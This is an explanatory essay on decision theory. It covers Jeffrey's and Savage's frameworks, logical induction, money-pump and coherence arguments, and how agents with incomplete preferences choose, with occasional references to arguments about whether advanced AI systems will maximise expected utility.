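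If Anna's desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, every rescaling of this kind would give some event a negative probability. Her probabilities would then be unique, and so would her desirabilities once a zero and unit were chosen. Otherwise, preferences fix only how probability and desirability combine. Savage would tell Anna and Ben apart by asking whether they would rather win a prize if it is sunny or if it rains. But in Jeffrey's theory a bet is also an event, so the rescaling changes its probability and desirability along with those of other events.

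Economists have traditionally distrusted talk of beliefs that preferences cannot reveal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, because reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to determine what someone believes. For those who want unique numbers, he adds conditions on the agent's judgements about which of two events is more likely. These judgements distinguish Anna, who thinks rain more likely than sun, from Ben, who doesn't. Richard Bradley instead adds conditional propositions, such as "if it is sunny tomorrow, I will win the prize", to the things an agent ranks. With some further axioms for these propositions, the probabilities become unique and the desirabilities unique up to positive linear transformation.

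Anyone who starts from beliefs and desires can avoid the problem. A reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggested adopting Jeffrey's equation as an axiom, alongside the axioms of probability, without deriving anything from preferences. The probabilities and utilities then describe the agent's attitudes, and nobody needs to recover them from its choices.

### Savage's impossible acts

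To get unique probabilities, Savage requires preferences about things that cannot happen. Suppose you are deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Savage's axioms require an outcome to be equally good in every state, but lemonade is better in hot weather, so "I drink lemonade" is too vague to be an outcome. We need "I drink lemonade in hot weather" and "I drink lemonade in cold weather", and the same for cocoa. Savage also requires you to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, which the philosopher John Broome named the rectangular field assumption. This includes impossible assignments, such as one that gives you "I drink lemonade in hot weather" if the weather is cold.

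With two states and four outcomes there are 4 × 4 = 16 acts, but only four are free of such contradictions. Describing the outcomes in more detail makes the requirement of equal goodness more plausible, but adds more impossible acts. If we leave those acts out, the ranking no longer covers enough acts for Savage's proof. James Dreier has argued that this isn't so important, but it's hard to see why a rational agent should have any opinion about hot-weather lemonade on a cold day.

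*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* turns this complaint into a general test. A decision theory should satisfy richness, meaning it can represent every proposition the agent can think about, including propositions about the agent, and austerity, meaning it includes only events the agent thinks possible. Savage's theory fails on austerity because it includes acts the agent thinks impossible, such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. It fails on richness because the agent assigns probabilities to states but not to its own acts. In Jeffrey's theory, "I will pick up the pen" is an event like any other, and the agent need not rank events it is certain will not happen.

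Austerity appears to rule out regret. Suppose you choose between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other empty, and then learn that you chose the empty one. You think you should have entered the other room, although you are now certain that you did not. Defenders of austerity answer that the useful part of this thought concerns the future, because you have learned which kind of room to choose if you face similar pairs again. They grant that some thoughts about what might have been can't be treated this way.

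It is doubtful that Jeffrey's theory fully satisfies richness. Every event in Bolker's algebra except the impossible one has a probability above 0. But if a constant of nature could take any value in a continuous range, you may give each exact value probability 0 without thinking it impossible. Bolker's algebra has to leave such events out, even though you can wonder whether the constant has a particular value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry, that an agent who treats its own acts as ordinary events is looking at its choices as a spectator would. Someone deciding whether to pick up a pen does not usually begin by estimating how likely they are to do it.

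### The button again

An agent that assigns values to events can handle the preference about the button (10 for ever pressing it, −10 for never doing so), although no computable function on worlds can represent it. In Demski's example, the agent initially gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ to pressing it on day t, counting from 1. The probabilities for the days (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on) add up to the other 1/2, so the agent's expected utility at the start is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10) = 0.

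Suppose n days pass without a press. The days still to come had a total probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and never pressing had 1/2. The agent now knows that one of these is true, so its probability of ever pressing is

(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

After one day this is 1/3, after two days 1/5 and after three days 1/9. The agent's expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3, then to −6, then to about −7.8. The agent never has to check an infinite sequence of days for a press. Demski adds that an agent with these numbers would press the button at once, since pressing is worth 10 and any doubt about pressing later makes waiting worth less.

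The example shows that an agent can calculate its expected utility even when no program can calculate the utility of each world. But it doesn't show that we must give up worlds, because someone who assigns probabilities to sets of worlds can do the same calculation, as Demski acknowledges.

Vanessa Kosoy asked how often the method would work, and gave a case in which it fails. Suppose we write a computer program by flipping a fair coin for each of its digits, then run it. If the program stops after exactly n steps, the button goes down on day n. The probability for any particular day is computable, because a program can read at most n digits in n steps, which leaves finitely many cases to check. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program ever stops. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

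If a program could compute Chaitin's constant to any precision, we could use it to work out whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved that no general method can do. A program with k digits has probability 1/2ᵏ. We can run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that have stopped so far. Once the total is less than 1/2ᵏ below Chaitin's constant, no other program with k digits can ever stop, because it would push the total above the constant. In Kosoy's case, the agent can find better and better lower limits for its expected utility, but it has no general way to tell how close they are to the true value.

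A remark Demski made to another reader suggests a way round this. The usual theory of probability requires the probability that the button ever goes down to equal the infinite sum of the probabilities for each day. Jeffrey's equation divides events into finitely many parts, and Demski argued that an agent could not enforce a rule about infinitely many numbers anyway. An agent without that rule could set the probability that the button ever goes down to a convenient number somewhat above Chaitin's constant. Its probabilities would then be computable, and consistent over every finite division. But the excess would be the probability that the button goes down, but not on any particular day. However many days passed without a press, the agent's confidence in a future press would never fall below a certain level.

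### Logical induction

Mennen also objected that in Jeffrey's theory probabilities change only when the agent gets new evidence, although people often change their minds just by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and by the laws of probability a claim cannot be less probable than something that implies it. So if the digit is a 7, an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

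"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent will buy or sell that share at a price equal to the probability it gives the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. Traders deal with the agent using strategies computable in polynomial time, which means roughly that the work does not grow too fast from day to day. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

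This forces an agent to learn. For example, suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2. A trader can buy the statement "run n will print 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 95 cents, and collect $1 when the program finishes. If the price were that low infinitely often, the trader's profits would have no limit, so after some point the agent must give each of these statements a probability of at least 0.95, long before anybody can check it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) generalises this argument to show that a trader could exploit any market that never learned a pattern that can be found in polynomial time.

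Demski proposes treating utility as another quantity for the traders to bet on. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a quantity a logically uncertain variable, meaning one with a definite value that the agent may not be able to work out. Information about utility could come in any form, including a judgement about an imaginary case. A trader that detected an inconsistency between the agent's values for two events could profit by correcting it, and would gain influence over later prices.

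In the simple button case, an agent of this kind presses if it has any doubt about pressing later. When there is something to gain by waiting, however, Demski accepts that it might procrastinate for ever. Suppose the prize for pressing starts at 10 and doubles each day, while never pressing is still worth −10. An agent that is 90 per cent sure it will press eventually values waiting on the first day at 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 or more, which beats 10. The same reasoning applies on each later day, so the agent never presses and ends up with −10. (If the prize could never exceed 20, an agent whose confidence stayed at 90 per cent would press once the prize rose above 17.)

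The market does not correct this mistake. If the agent kept predicting that it would press tomorrow, traders would bet against it and win each time. But no finite number of days refutes the prediction that it will press some day, so traders who bet against that may never collect. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a statement nobody can disprove keeps a probability above 0 even in the limit. Demski compares the agent's belief, which is false but consistent, to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number. He thinks people who built such a system might object strongly to its behaviour, and leaves open how they could teach it to press.

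Logical induction is also far from a theory of choice. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and not designed for making decisions. Their guarantees are about its eventual behaviour, and they prove that a logical inductor would still be one if someone ruined all its beliefs on the 23rd day.

### Is there still a utility function?

Jeffrey's theory still has a utility function, but it is defined on events instead of worlds. This function, called desirability, assigns numbers to events, and Bolker's theorem represents the agent as ranking events by those numbers. Anyone who has probabilities and utilities for worlds can calculate a desirability for each event by averaging. Demski had heard that a conversion in the opposite direction also exists, but had not been able to find it. We can reconstruct worlds from events by treating each world as a consistent specification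 of which events are true. But Demski argues that a program might be able to compute the agent's values for events without being able to compute a matching utility for each of these worlds. He allows that the two theories might describe the same range of minds, but thinks Jeffrey's describes more of the ones that a computer could run.

Demski makes the bolder claim that logical induction entirely replaces the idea of a utility function. It does remove the idea that the agent starts with one fixed function and merely consults it. At any moment the agent's values are partly inconsistent, and they keep changing as it thinks. But it also has a number for each event it has considered, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these expectations converge. An economist could reasonably say that the agent has a utility function that it never finishes working out.

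Both versions still require a single ranking that covers everything. Bolker's theorem assumes completeness, and a market that sets a price for every statement makes any two of them comparable. Austerity makes completeness easier to satisfy, because the agent can ignore whatever it thinks impossible, but richness makes it harder, because the agent must compare a dry picnic with the end of malaria, and both with a change in its own beliefs. Bradley has developed a version in which agents still evaluate events but may leave some pairs unranked.

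## Would an agent that does not maximise utility be exploited?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker each proved that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if its preferences obey certain axioms, but they did not prove that an agent must obey those axioms. The most common argument that it must is that an agent that breaks them will do worse by its own standards. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Proponents of the argument claim that any agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. In 2007 Steve Omohundro used this claim to argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument.

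### Paying to go round in circles

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, opens with an example set in a dean's office in 1955. The university has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 a year. You prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 to exchange one contract for another. You pay to move from full to assistant professor, then to associate, then back to full. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer you the same trades again.

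This works only if you consider each offer without looking ahead. If you know from the start that the dean will make exactly these three offers, you can reason backwards from the last one. If you held the associate contract, you would pay to get the full professorship back, so accepting the second offer would eventually put you back where you began, $60 poorer. You would rather be an assistant professor who has paid $20, so you accept the first offer, refuse the second, and leave with a contract you prefer to the one you came with.

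Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. You hold the full professorship, and the dean stops as soon as you accept one of these:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Exchange it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Exchange it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

If you reached the third offer, you would accept it, because you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. So at the second offer, your real choice is between the associate and assistant professorships, and you would choose associate. At the first offer, your real choice is therefore between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship, and you choose the full professorship. This time, looking ahead leads you to pay $20 for a contract that you could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

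To conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs several assumptions.

- If you prefer one thing to another, there is some sum, however small, that you would pay to exchange them.
- You know every offer in advance. Otherwise your loss might only show that the dean knew more than you did.
- You can predict your later choices and take them into account.
- At each point you choose only by your preferences among the options still open, whatever you planned or turned down before. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
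- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- Preferences that would force you to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational even if you never face that situation.

People who reject money-pump arguments usually deny separability. A resolute agent, for example, could plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan. Gustafsson answers that at the third offer this agent would turn down a contract it prefers, all things considered. It could instead change its preferences to match its plan, but then it would avoid the loss only by giving up its cyclic preferences.

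Another objection is that money-pump arguments would make even a simple preference for more money irrational. In one example, you receive an endless series of offers. Each adds to the money you have gained so far, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a fee. If you simply prefer more money to less, you seem to have a reason to accept every offer, and so to lose money. Gustafsson replies that with foresight you would see this loss coming, so you cannot be required to accept every offer. But wherever you stop, one more offer would have brought you a larger sum, so even a perfect utility maximiser follows a dominated strategy in an endless series. Gustafsson concludes that paying for what you could have kept is a sign of irrationality, but merely missing a sure gain is not.

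### Is there a theorem?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the claim about dominated strategies does not follow from any of the theorems cited to support it.

Three of them are the representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker. Each assumes completeness, among other axioms, and none is about trades or losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that an agent with incomplete preferences does not maximise expected utility, but not that anything bad will happen to it. Levine calls the theorem a "coherence theorem", but he uses the term for theorems that derive utility maximisation from axioms about preferences.

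Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses. Suppose you think there is a 0.6 chance of rain tomorrow and also a 0.6 chance of no rain. You should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If you buy both, you spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Assuming that you bet at the odds your beliefs suggest, a bookmaker can find a set of bets that guarantees you a loss if and only if your degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A related argument shows that a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss for anyone who revises their beliefs on new evidence in a way that departs from the standard Bayesian rule. But these arguments constrain only beliefs, so someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability may still have cyclic preferences.

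The complete class theorem comes closer. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do after each possible observation. In the earlier umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, and taking it is worth 6 either way. Suppose the agent could instead take a raincoat, worth 5 either way. The umbrella dominates the raincoat, so no probability of rain makes the raincoat the best choice, whereas each of the other options is best for some probabilities. The theorem generalises this example. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

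To prove this, we plot each policy as a point, with one axis for its utility in each state. A flat surface then separates the available policies from any that would dominate the agent's own, and the tilt of the surface gives the probabilities. But we can't plot a policy until we have a number for its utility in each state, so the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

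Yudkowsky replied that money pumps can supply the missing axioms. He argued that an exploiter can charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade, and that an agent who cannot rank two goods has no reason to object if the exploiter swaps them in whichever direction is useful. Combined with the complete class theorem, this would give the result that Thornley said did not exist. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out cycles but does not establish transitivity, and that an agent can have a reason to object to a swap between goods it does not rank. He also said that the conclusion of a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it depends on substantive assumptions about rational choice. This last point is partly verbal, since anyone can state the assumptions as premises and derive the conclusion from them, but the dispute about whether those premises are true is substantive.

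### Trading between things you cannot rank

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley imagines that you find a scuba diving holiday and a safari impossible to compare. Adding $50 of spending money to the scuba holiday does not make you prefer it, as it would if you were indifferent between the two. You start with scuba plus $50. Someone offers you the safari in exchange, and since you rank neither above the other, you may agree. They then offer you plain scuba for the safari, and again you may agree. You end up with the holiday you started with, minus the $50.

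Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997. Unlike the dean's offers, it does not force you into a loss, because your preferences also allow you to refuse either exchange. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this loss by forbidding you to take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up scuba plus $50, the rule excludes plain scuba, so you keep the safari.

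Thornley also argues that the rule never makes you act against a preference, provided that you know what offers are coming, can look ahead, and have transitive strict preferences. If the rule excludes an option because it is worse than something you turned down, then by transitivity it also excludes every option you like even less. It therefore never forces you to choose an option you like less than one it excludes. Nor does it exclude every option, because with foresight you would not have moved on to a choice in which every option was worse than something you were giving up.

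Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because they violate separability. Once you have exchanged the scuba holiday with $50, it is gone, and he regards that loss as a sunk cost. You now face the same two options as someone who simply owns the safari and is offered plain scuba, and that person may choose either. In his view, your mistake was the first exchange, because it risked leaving you with plain scuba and could not lead to anything you preferred to what you had. He thinks a rational agent would take precautions against such risks.

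But an agent that takes these precautions is open to another pump. Suppose you hold plain scuba, and sums as small as $20 make no difference to whether you can rank it against the safari. A travel agent makes up to four offers and stops when you accept one:

1. Pay $10 and keep the scuba holiday.
2. Pay $20 and keep the scuba holiday.
3. Exchange it for the safari.
4. Exchange it for the safari and pay $10.

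You might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks paying $10 for a safari that you could have had for nothing. As a precaution, you would accept the third. Your choice at the second offer is therefore between paying $20 to keep scuba and taking the safari, and again you might choose either. This means that refusing the first offer risks paying $20 instead of $10, so you pay the $10 as a precaution, even though you could have kept your holiday for free by refusing every offer.

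An agent that follows Thornley's rule pays nothing. If it has refused to pay $10 to keep scuba, it will not later pay $20, and if it has refused a free safari, it will not later take one that costs $10. The argument for completeness therefore depends on whether a rational agent may let options that are no longer available affect its choice.

Gustafsson accepts that, on his view, you should not exchange scuba plus $50 for the safari even if you are certain that you would then keep the safari. This is puzzling, because you would in effect be choosing between two holidays that you cannot rank, and it is hard to see what is wrong with picking one of them. He may be right that rationality does not require anyone to follow the rule, but an agent that does follow it avoids the loss and never has to choose something it likes less. Bradley likewise concludes that agents with incomplete preferences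 can be rational over a series of choices, and suggests that the relation between what you prefer and what you may rationally choose is subtler than theorists usually assume.

### Does the rule complete the agent's preferences?

After turning down scuba plus $50, the agent will choose the safari over plain scuba, as if it preferred the safari. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences play dominated strategies and will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences. Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only agents that evaluate each trade without looking ahead. But his rule might still be a commitment of the same kind.

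The agent does differ from a utility maximiser. A utility maximiser willing to trade scuba plus $50 for the safari must value the safari at least as highly, so it must always prefer the safari to plain scuba. Thornley's agent may choose plain scuba over the safari if nobody has offered it the $50. One reader suggested thinking of such an agent as rolling a die before each game to pick a utility function, then maximising that function until the game ends. Another thought this made it only slightly different from an ordinary utility maximiser. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of unranked pairs, and that one with many may behave quite differently.

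Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent following a similar rule never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain in any finite series of choices, even when chance affects the outcome. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It rejects any plan that is worse than another available plan. If several plans remain, it avoids any that are worse than one available earlier.

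Petersen denies that this amounts to completing the agent's preferences. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along, because either choice was acceptable at the start. One reader objected that Petersen had only moved the problem to the start, since the agent in effect completes its preferences when it picks a plan.

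The objection has some force for an agent that treats its whole life as one series of choices. The more it turns down, the more the rule excludes later, so a holiday it refused years ago might still limit what it can accept. Petersen's answer is clearest for agents that come across options they had never considered. He proves that in these cases the rule can settle some unranked pairs, but that the number of mutually unranked options permanently limits how far this can go, so some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent faces.

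### Does competition eliminate agents that can be exploited?

Some people care more about whether agents with exploitable preferences will last than about whether those preferences are irrational. In September 2026, Levine gave "selection against exploitable inconsistencies" as one reason to expect agents to behave as if they maximised expected utility. An agent with cyclic preferences pays for each trade round the cycle and ends up poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that behave like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. He added that reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, uses an explicit objective, although the trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal.

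Levine's example concerns cycles, and selection against cycles would not also remove incomplete preferences from an agent that follows Thornley's rule. The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that selection would even remove every cycle. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose a board has three members. Alice prefers Z to X and X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z and Z to X. The board would then choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each by two votes to one. Companies keep voting, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

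Bales argues more generally that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it sounds. It helps only if someone knows your preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and has the right goods to offer. Such a person could usually exploit you more easily by lying to you, threatening you, or using better knowledge of the stock market. Immunity is also hard to achieve, because nobody can calculate expected utilities exactly for a very detailed model of the world, and working on your preferences takes time that you could spend learning about finance. Bales therefore expects competition to push agents towards maximising expected utility mainly in situations that they often face and where someone might really exploit them.

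A reader of Thornley's argument pointed out that an agent can lose resources even if nobody exploits it. If it would rather be near apples than bananas, near bananas than carrots, and near carrots than apples, it might walk round a room containing all three for ever. This is a better reason to expect selection against cyclic preferences than the story about the dean, because nobody has to know the agent's preferences. But it matters only if the agent is often in situations like this.

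### The axioms one by one

The exploitation argument is strongest against cycles of strict preference. The dean's revised offers exploit even an agent with foresight, and Gustafsson's argument does not assume completeness.

Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles of strict preference. Suppose you prefer A to B and B to C, but are indifferent between A and C. You hold C, pay $1 to exchange it for B, and pay another $1 to exchange B for A. Someone then offers you C and $1 for A, and you accept because A and C are equally good to you. You have C again and are $1 poorer. Gustafsson uses more careful versions of this scheme to extend his argument to any cycle with at least one strict preference, again without assuming completeness.

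This leaves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but cannot rank A against C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. If it foresaw these trades, it would choose A at the start and lose nothing. But one of Thornley's readers noticed that it would also pay a penny to choose A immediately, just to avoid the later offers. Thornley agreed that this seemed irrational, though it is not a dominated strategy. He also became less confident that advanced AI systems would know in advance what trades they would face, and without that knowledge they could be exploited in this way.

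Suppose you prefer $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. These preferences violate the independence axiom, because mixing each option in the first pair with a 1/3 chance of nothing gives the second pair. Now suppose you own a ticket with a 2/3 chance of getting you a coin toss for $3 million, so your overall chance of the money is 1/3. Someone tells you that, unless you pay them $100 now, they will offer you $1 million in place of the toss if you get it. You know you would accept, so refusing to pay gives you a 2/3 chance of $1 million. You prefer your original ticket, even at a cost of $100, so you pay to keep what you already had.

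This pump does not require completeness either, but it depends on separability. You could escape it by resolving to refuse both offers, but then, unlike an agent that follows Thornley's rule, you would have to toss the coin when you would rather have the $1 million. The pump also rules out only this kind of direct reversal, and Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity to establish the full axiom.

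Gustafsson finds no true money pump for continuity. Suppose you prefer two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the sake of the second bar. You would then give up half a bar to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, or even a one-in-a-trillion risk. Gustafsson thinks this is close to exploitation, because you give up a fixed amount for a reduction in risk that can be as small as we like. But you do get that reduction in return, so the loss is not certain. Bales adds that a system could reasonably accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance at all of infinitely many people suffering.

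Of the axioms for which there is a true money pump, completeness is the one that exploitation arguments give the least support. An agent can avoid the loss by ranking every pair of options, or by taking account of what it has turned down. Petersen cites a result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that helps explain why. If an agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them. The pumps that work without completeness therefore give the agent a reason to have preferences that it could complete, but no reason to complete them.

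## What if a rational agent cannot rank every pair of options?

An agent with incomplete preferences has no utility function of the usual kind, so it cannot decide what to do by maximising expected utility. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield think this is a fault in the theory, not the agent. People often have gaps in their preferences without seeming irrational. Completeness also appears to require preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes, which is more than a finite mind can manage.

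### Indifference, ignorance and incomparability

Suppose you have no preference between a picnic and going bowling. Then the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. You would rather pay the old fare, but you still don't prefer bowling. If you had considered the picnic and bowling equally good, you should now prefer bowling, because the picnic has become slightly worse. So you were not indifferent between them, even though you preferred neither. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Bales and colleagues give another version, in which you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but the offer does not settle whom to save.

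Perhaps you do have a preference and just don't know what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who has one utility function but cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are very close. This does not fit the picnic case, since you can easily tell the cheaper picnic from the more expensive one. A better fit is that you know a cheaper picnic is always better but don't know how much you would enjoy any picnic. But then more information should help, and in the meantime you could go by your best estimate. Two options are incomparable for you if, even once you knew everything relevant, you would neither rank one above the other nor regard them as equal. It may be hard to tell by introspection which of these situations you are in.

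Incomparability is easiest to understand when an agent cares about more than one thing. Suppose you judge holidays by excitement and rest. A skiing holiday, A, scores 8 for excitement and 3 for rest, or (8, 3). A beach holiday, B, scores (3, 8). Adding a little spending money to A gives A+, which scores (8.1, 3.1). You prefer A+ to A because it is better in both respects. But if you have no fixed rate for trading excitement against rest, you may rank neither A nor A+ against B.

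No single utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give A and B the same number, since you prefer neither, and A+ and B the same number for the same reason. A and A+ would then have the same number, although you prefer A+.

### A set of utility functions

We can describe your preferences with many utility functions instead. Let w be the weight you give to excitement and 1 − w the weight you give to rest. The three holidays are then worth

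A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
A+: 8.1w + 3.1(1 − w) = 3.1 + 5w
B: 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w.

A+ is better than A at every weight. A is better than B when w is above 0.5, and A+ is better than B when w is above 0.49. If every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 seems reasonable to you, some of the resulting functions rank B above A+ and others rank A+ above B. If only weights between 0.495 and 0.505 seem reasonable, the functions still differ in how they rank A and B, but they all rank A+ above B, so adding the spending money is enough to decide the choice.

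Robert Aumann began work on a general theorem of this kind in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved it in 2004. It concerns preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. If these preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity (a preference that holds throughout a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit), then there is a set of utility functions such that L ≽ M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers the special case in which one function is enough.

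Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, suggest thinking of the utility functions as an agent's different selves. If the agent's preferences are incomplete but transitive, it counts L at least as good as M only when every self does. If they are not transitive either, the selves form a collection of groups, and the agent counts L at least as good as M when at least one member of every group does. Giving up completeness therefore changes expected utility theory much less than giving up transitivity as well.

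The utility functions in a set can all rank a sure thing above a gamble even if they differ on whether it ranks above each of the gamble's prizes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, imagine a choice between a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You may be unable to rank the first package against either of the others. But the gamble gives you $150,000 and 30 days on average, so if the value of an extra dollar or an extra day doesn't depend on how many of either you already have, the sure package is better however you weigh money against time off.

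Many philosophers think that rationality constrains only the preferences you have, and does not require you to have one about every pair of options. Richard Jeffrey added that it should be possible to fill the gaps in your preferences without breaking the other axioms. Most decision theorists accept this condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The holiday preferences meet it, since settling on w = 0.55, for example, would rank all three holidays and keep A+ above A.

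Other preferences fail Jeffrey's condition, which requires only that some utility maximiser could share the preferences you have. Suppose you prefer a car to a boat and a piano to a guitar, but prefer a coin toss between the boat and the guitar to one between the car and the piano. You have never considered a toss between the boat and the piano. Independence requires you to rank this toss below the car-or-piano toss, because you prefer the car to the boat, and above the boat-or-guitar toss, because you prefer the piano to the guitar. By transitivity you must then prefer car-or-piano to boat-or-guitar, which is the opposite of your original preference. Jeffrey's condition forbids such preferences, but it does not require you to fill any gaps in them.

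### Choosing without a full ranking

An agent like this needs a rule for choosing. Suppose any weight from 0 to 1 is reasonable, and add a city break, C, that scores (4, 4).

| Holiday | Scores | Does another holiday beat it on every weighting? | Is it best on some weighting? | Lowest utility on any weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 3) | Yes, A+ | No | 3 |
| A+ | (8.1, 3.1) | No | Yes | 3.1 |
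| B | (3, 8) | No | Yes | 3 |
| C | (4, 4) | No | No | 4 |

The most permissive rule, maximality, rejects an option only if another is better according to every function. It rejects A and allows the rest. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, allows only options that are best according to at least one function, so it also rejects C. A third rule picks the option whose lowest utility across the functions is highest, which is C.

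C is a strange choice because a coin toss between A+ and B would score (5.55, 5.55) on average, which is better than C on every weighting. If the coin toss were an option, maximality would reject C too. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* describes a similar case, in which a cake is slightly more delicious than the healthiest dessert and slightly healthier than the most delicious one, but is not the best choice on any acceptable weighting of health against taste.

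The worst-case rule has further problems. If C were not available, the rule would rank A and B equally but A+ above B, because 3.1 is more than 3. A trivial improvement would then decide the choice, and the small-improvement argument was meant to show that you need not let it. The rule also depends on arbitrary units. Doubling all the scores for excitement does not change which holidays are more exciting, but it changes the rule's choice from C to B. Bales and colleagues reject a related rule, which compares actions by their worst possible outcomes, as absurdly pessimistic. They add that in many real decisions the worst possible outcome is the same whatever you do.

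E-admissibility requires more information than maximality does. Two utility functions, one for pure excitement and one for pure rest, produce the same preference relation as the whole range of weights, because a lottery that beats another on both functions also beats it on every weighting in between. But suppose the city break scored (6, 6). It would be best when the weights are equal, but not at either extreme. Whether it is E-admissible therefore depends on which weightings you take seriously, and you cannot infer those from your preference relation.

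### Hare's puzzle

The philosopher Caspar Hare described a case in which two attractive rules for such agents conflict. In *Take the sugar* (2010), he considers preferences like yours between holidays, which a small bonus does not settle. Doody presents the puzzle with two closed boxes. A fair coin has determined which box contains a voucher for the skiing holiday and which contains one for the beach holiday. Someone then adds a little money to the larger box. You know all this but not how the coin landed. With B+ for the beach holiday plus the money, scoring (3.1, 8.1), your options are:

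| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A+ | B+ |
| Regular box | B | A |

The obvious reason to take the larger box is that it gives you the same chances of the same holidays, plus extra money. Every utility function in your set ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so they all give the larger box a higher expected utility. In the example, the larger box is worth 5.6 and the regular box 5.5 on any weighting. Hare cautiously favours the view that you should compare options this way, which he calls prospectism.

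But however the coin landed, the larger box contains nothing you prefer to the contents of the regular one. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between A+ and B, and you don't prefer A+. If it landed tails, you are choosing between B+ and A, and you don't prefer B+. Bales and colleagues hold that an option is permissible if, in every possible state, it is no worse than its alternatives, so on their view you may take either box.

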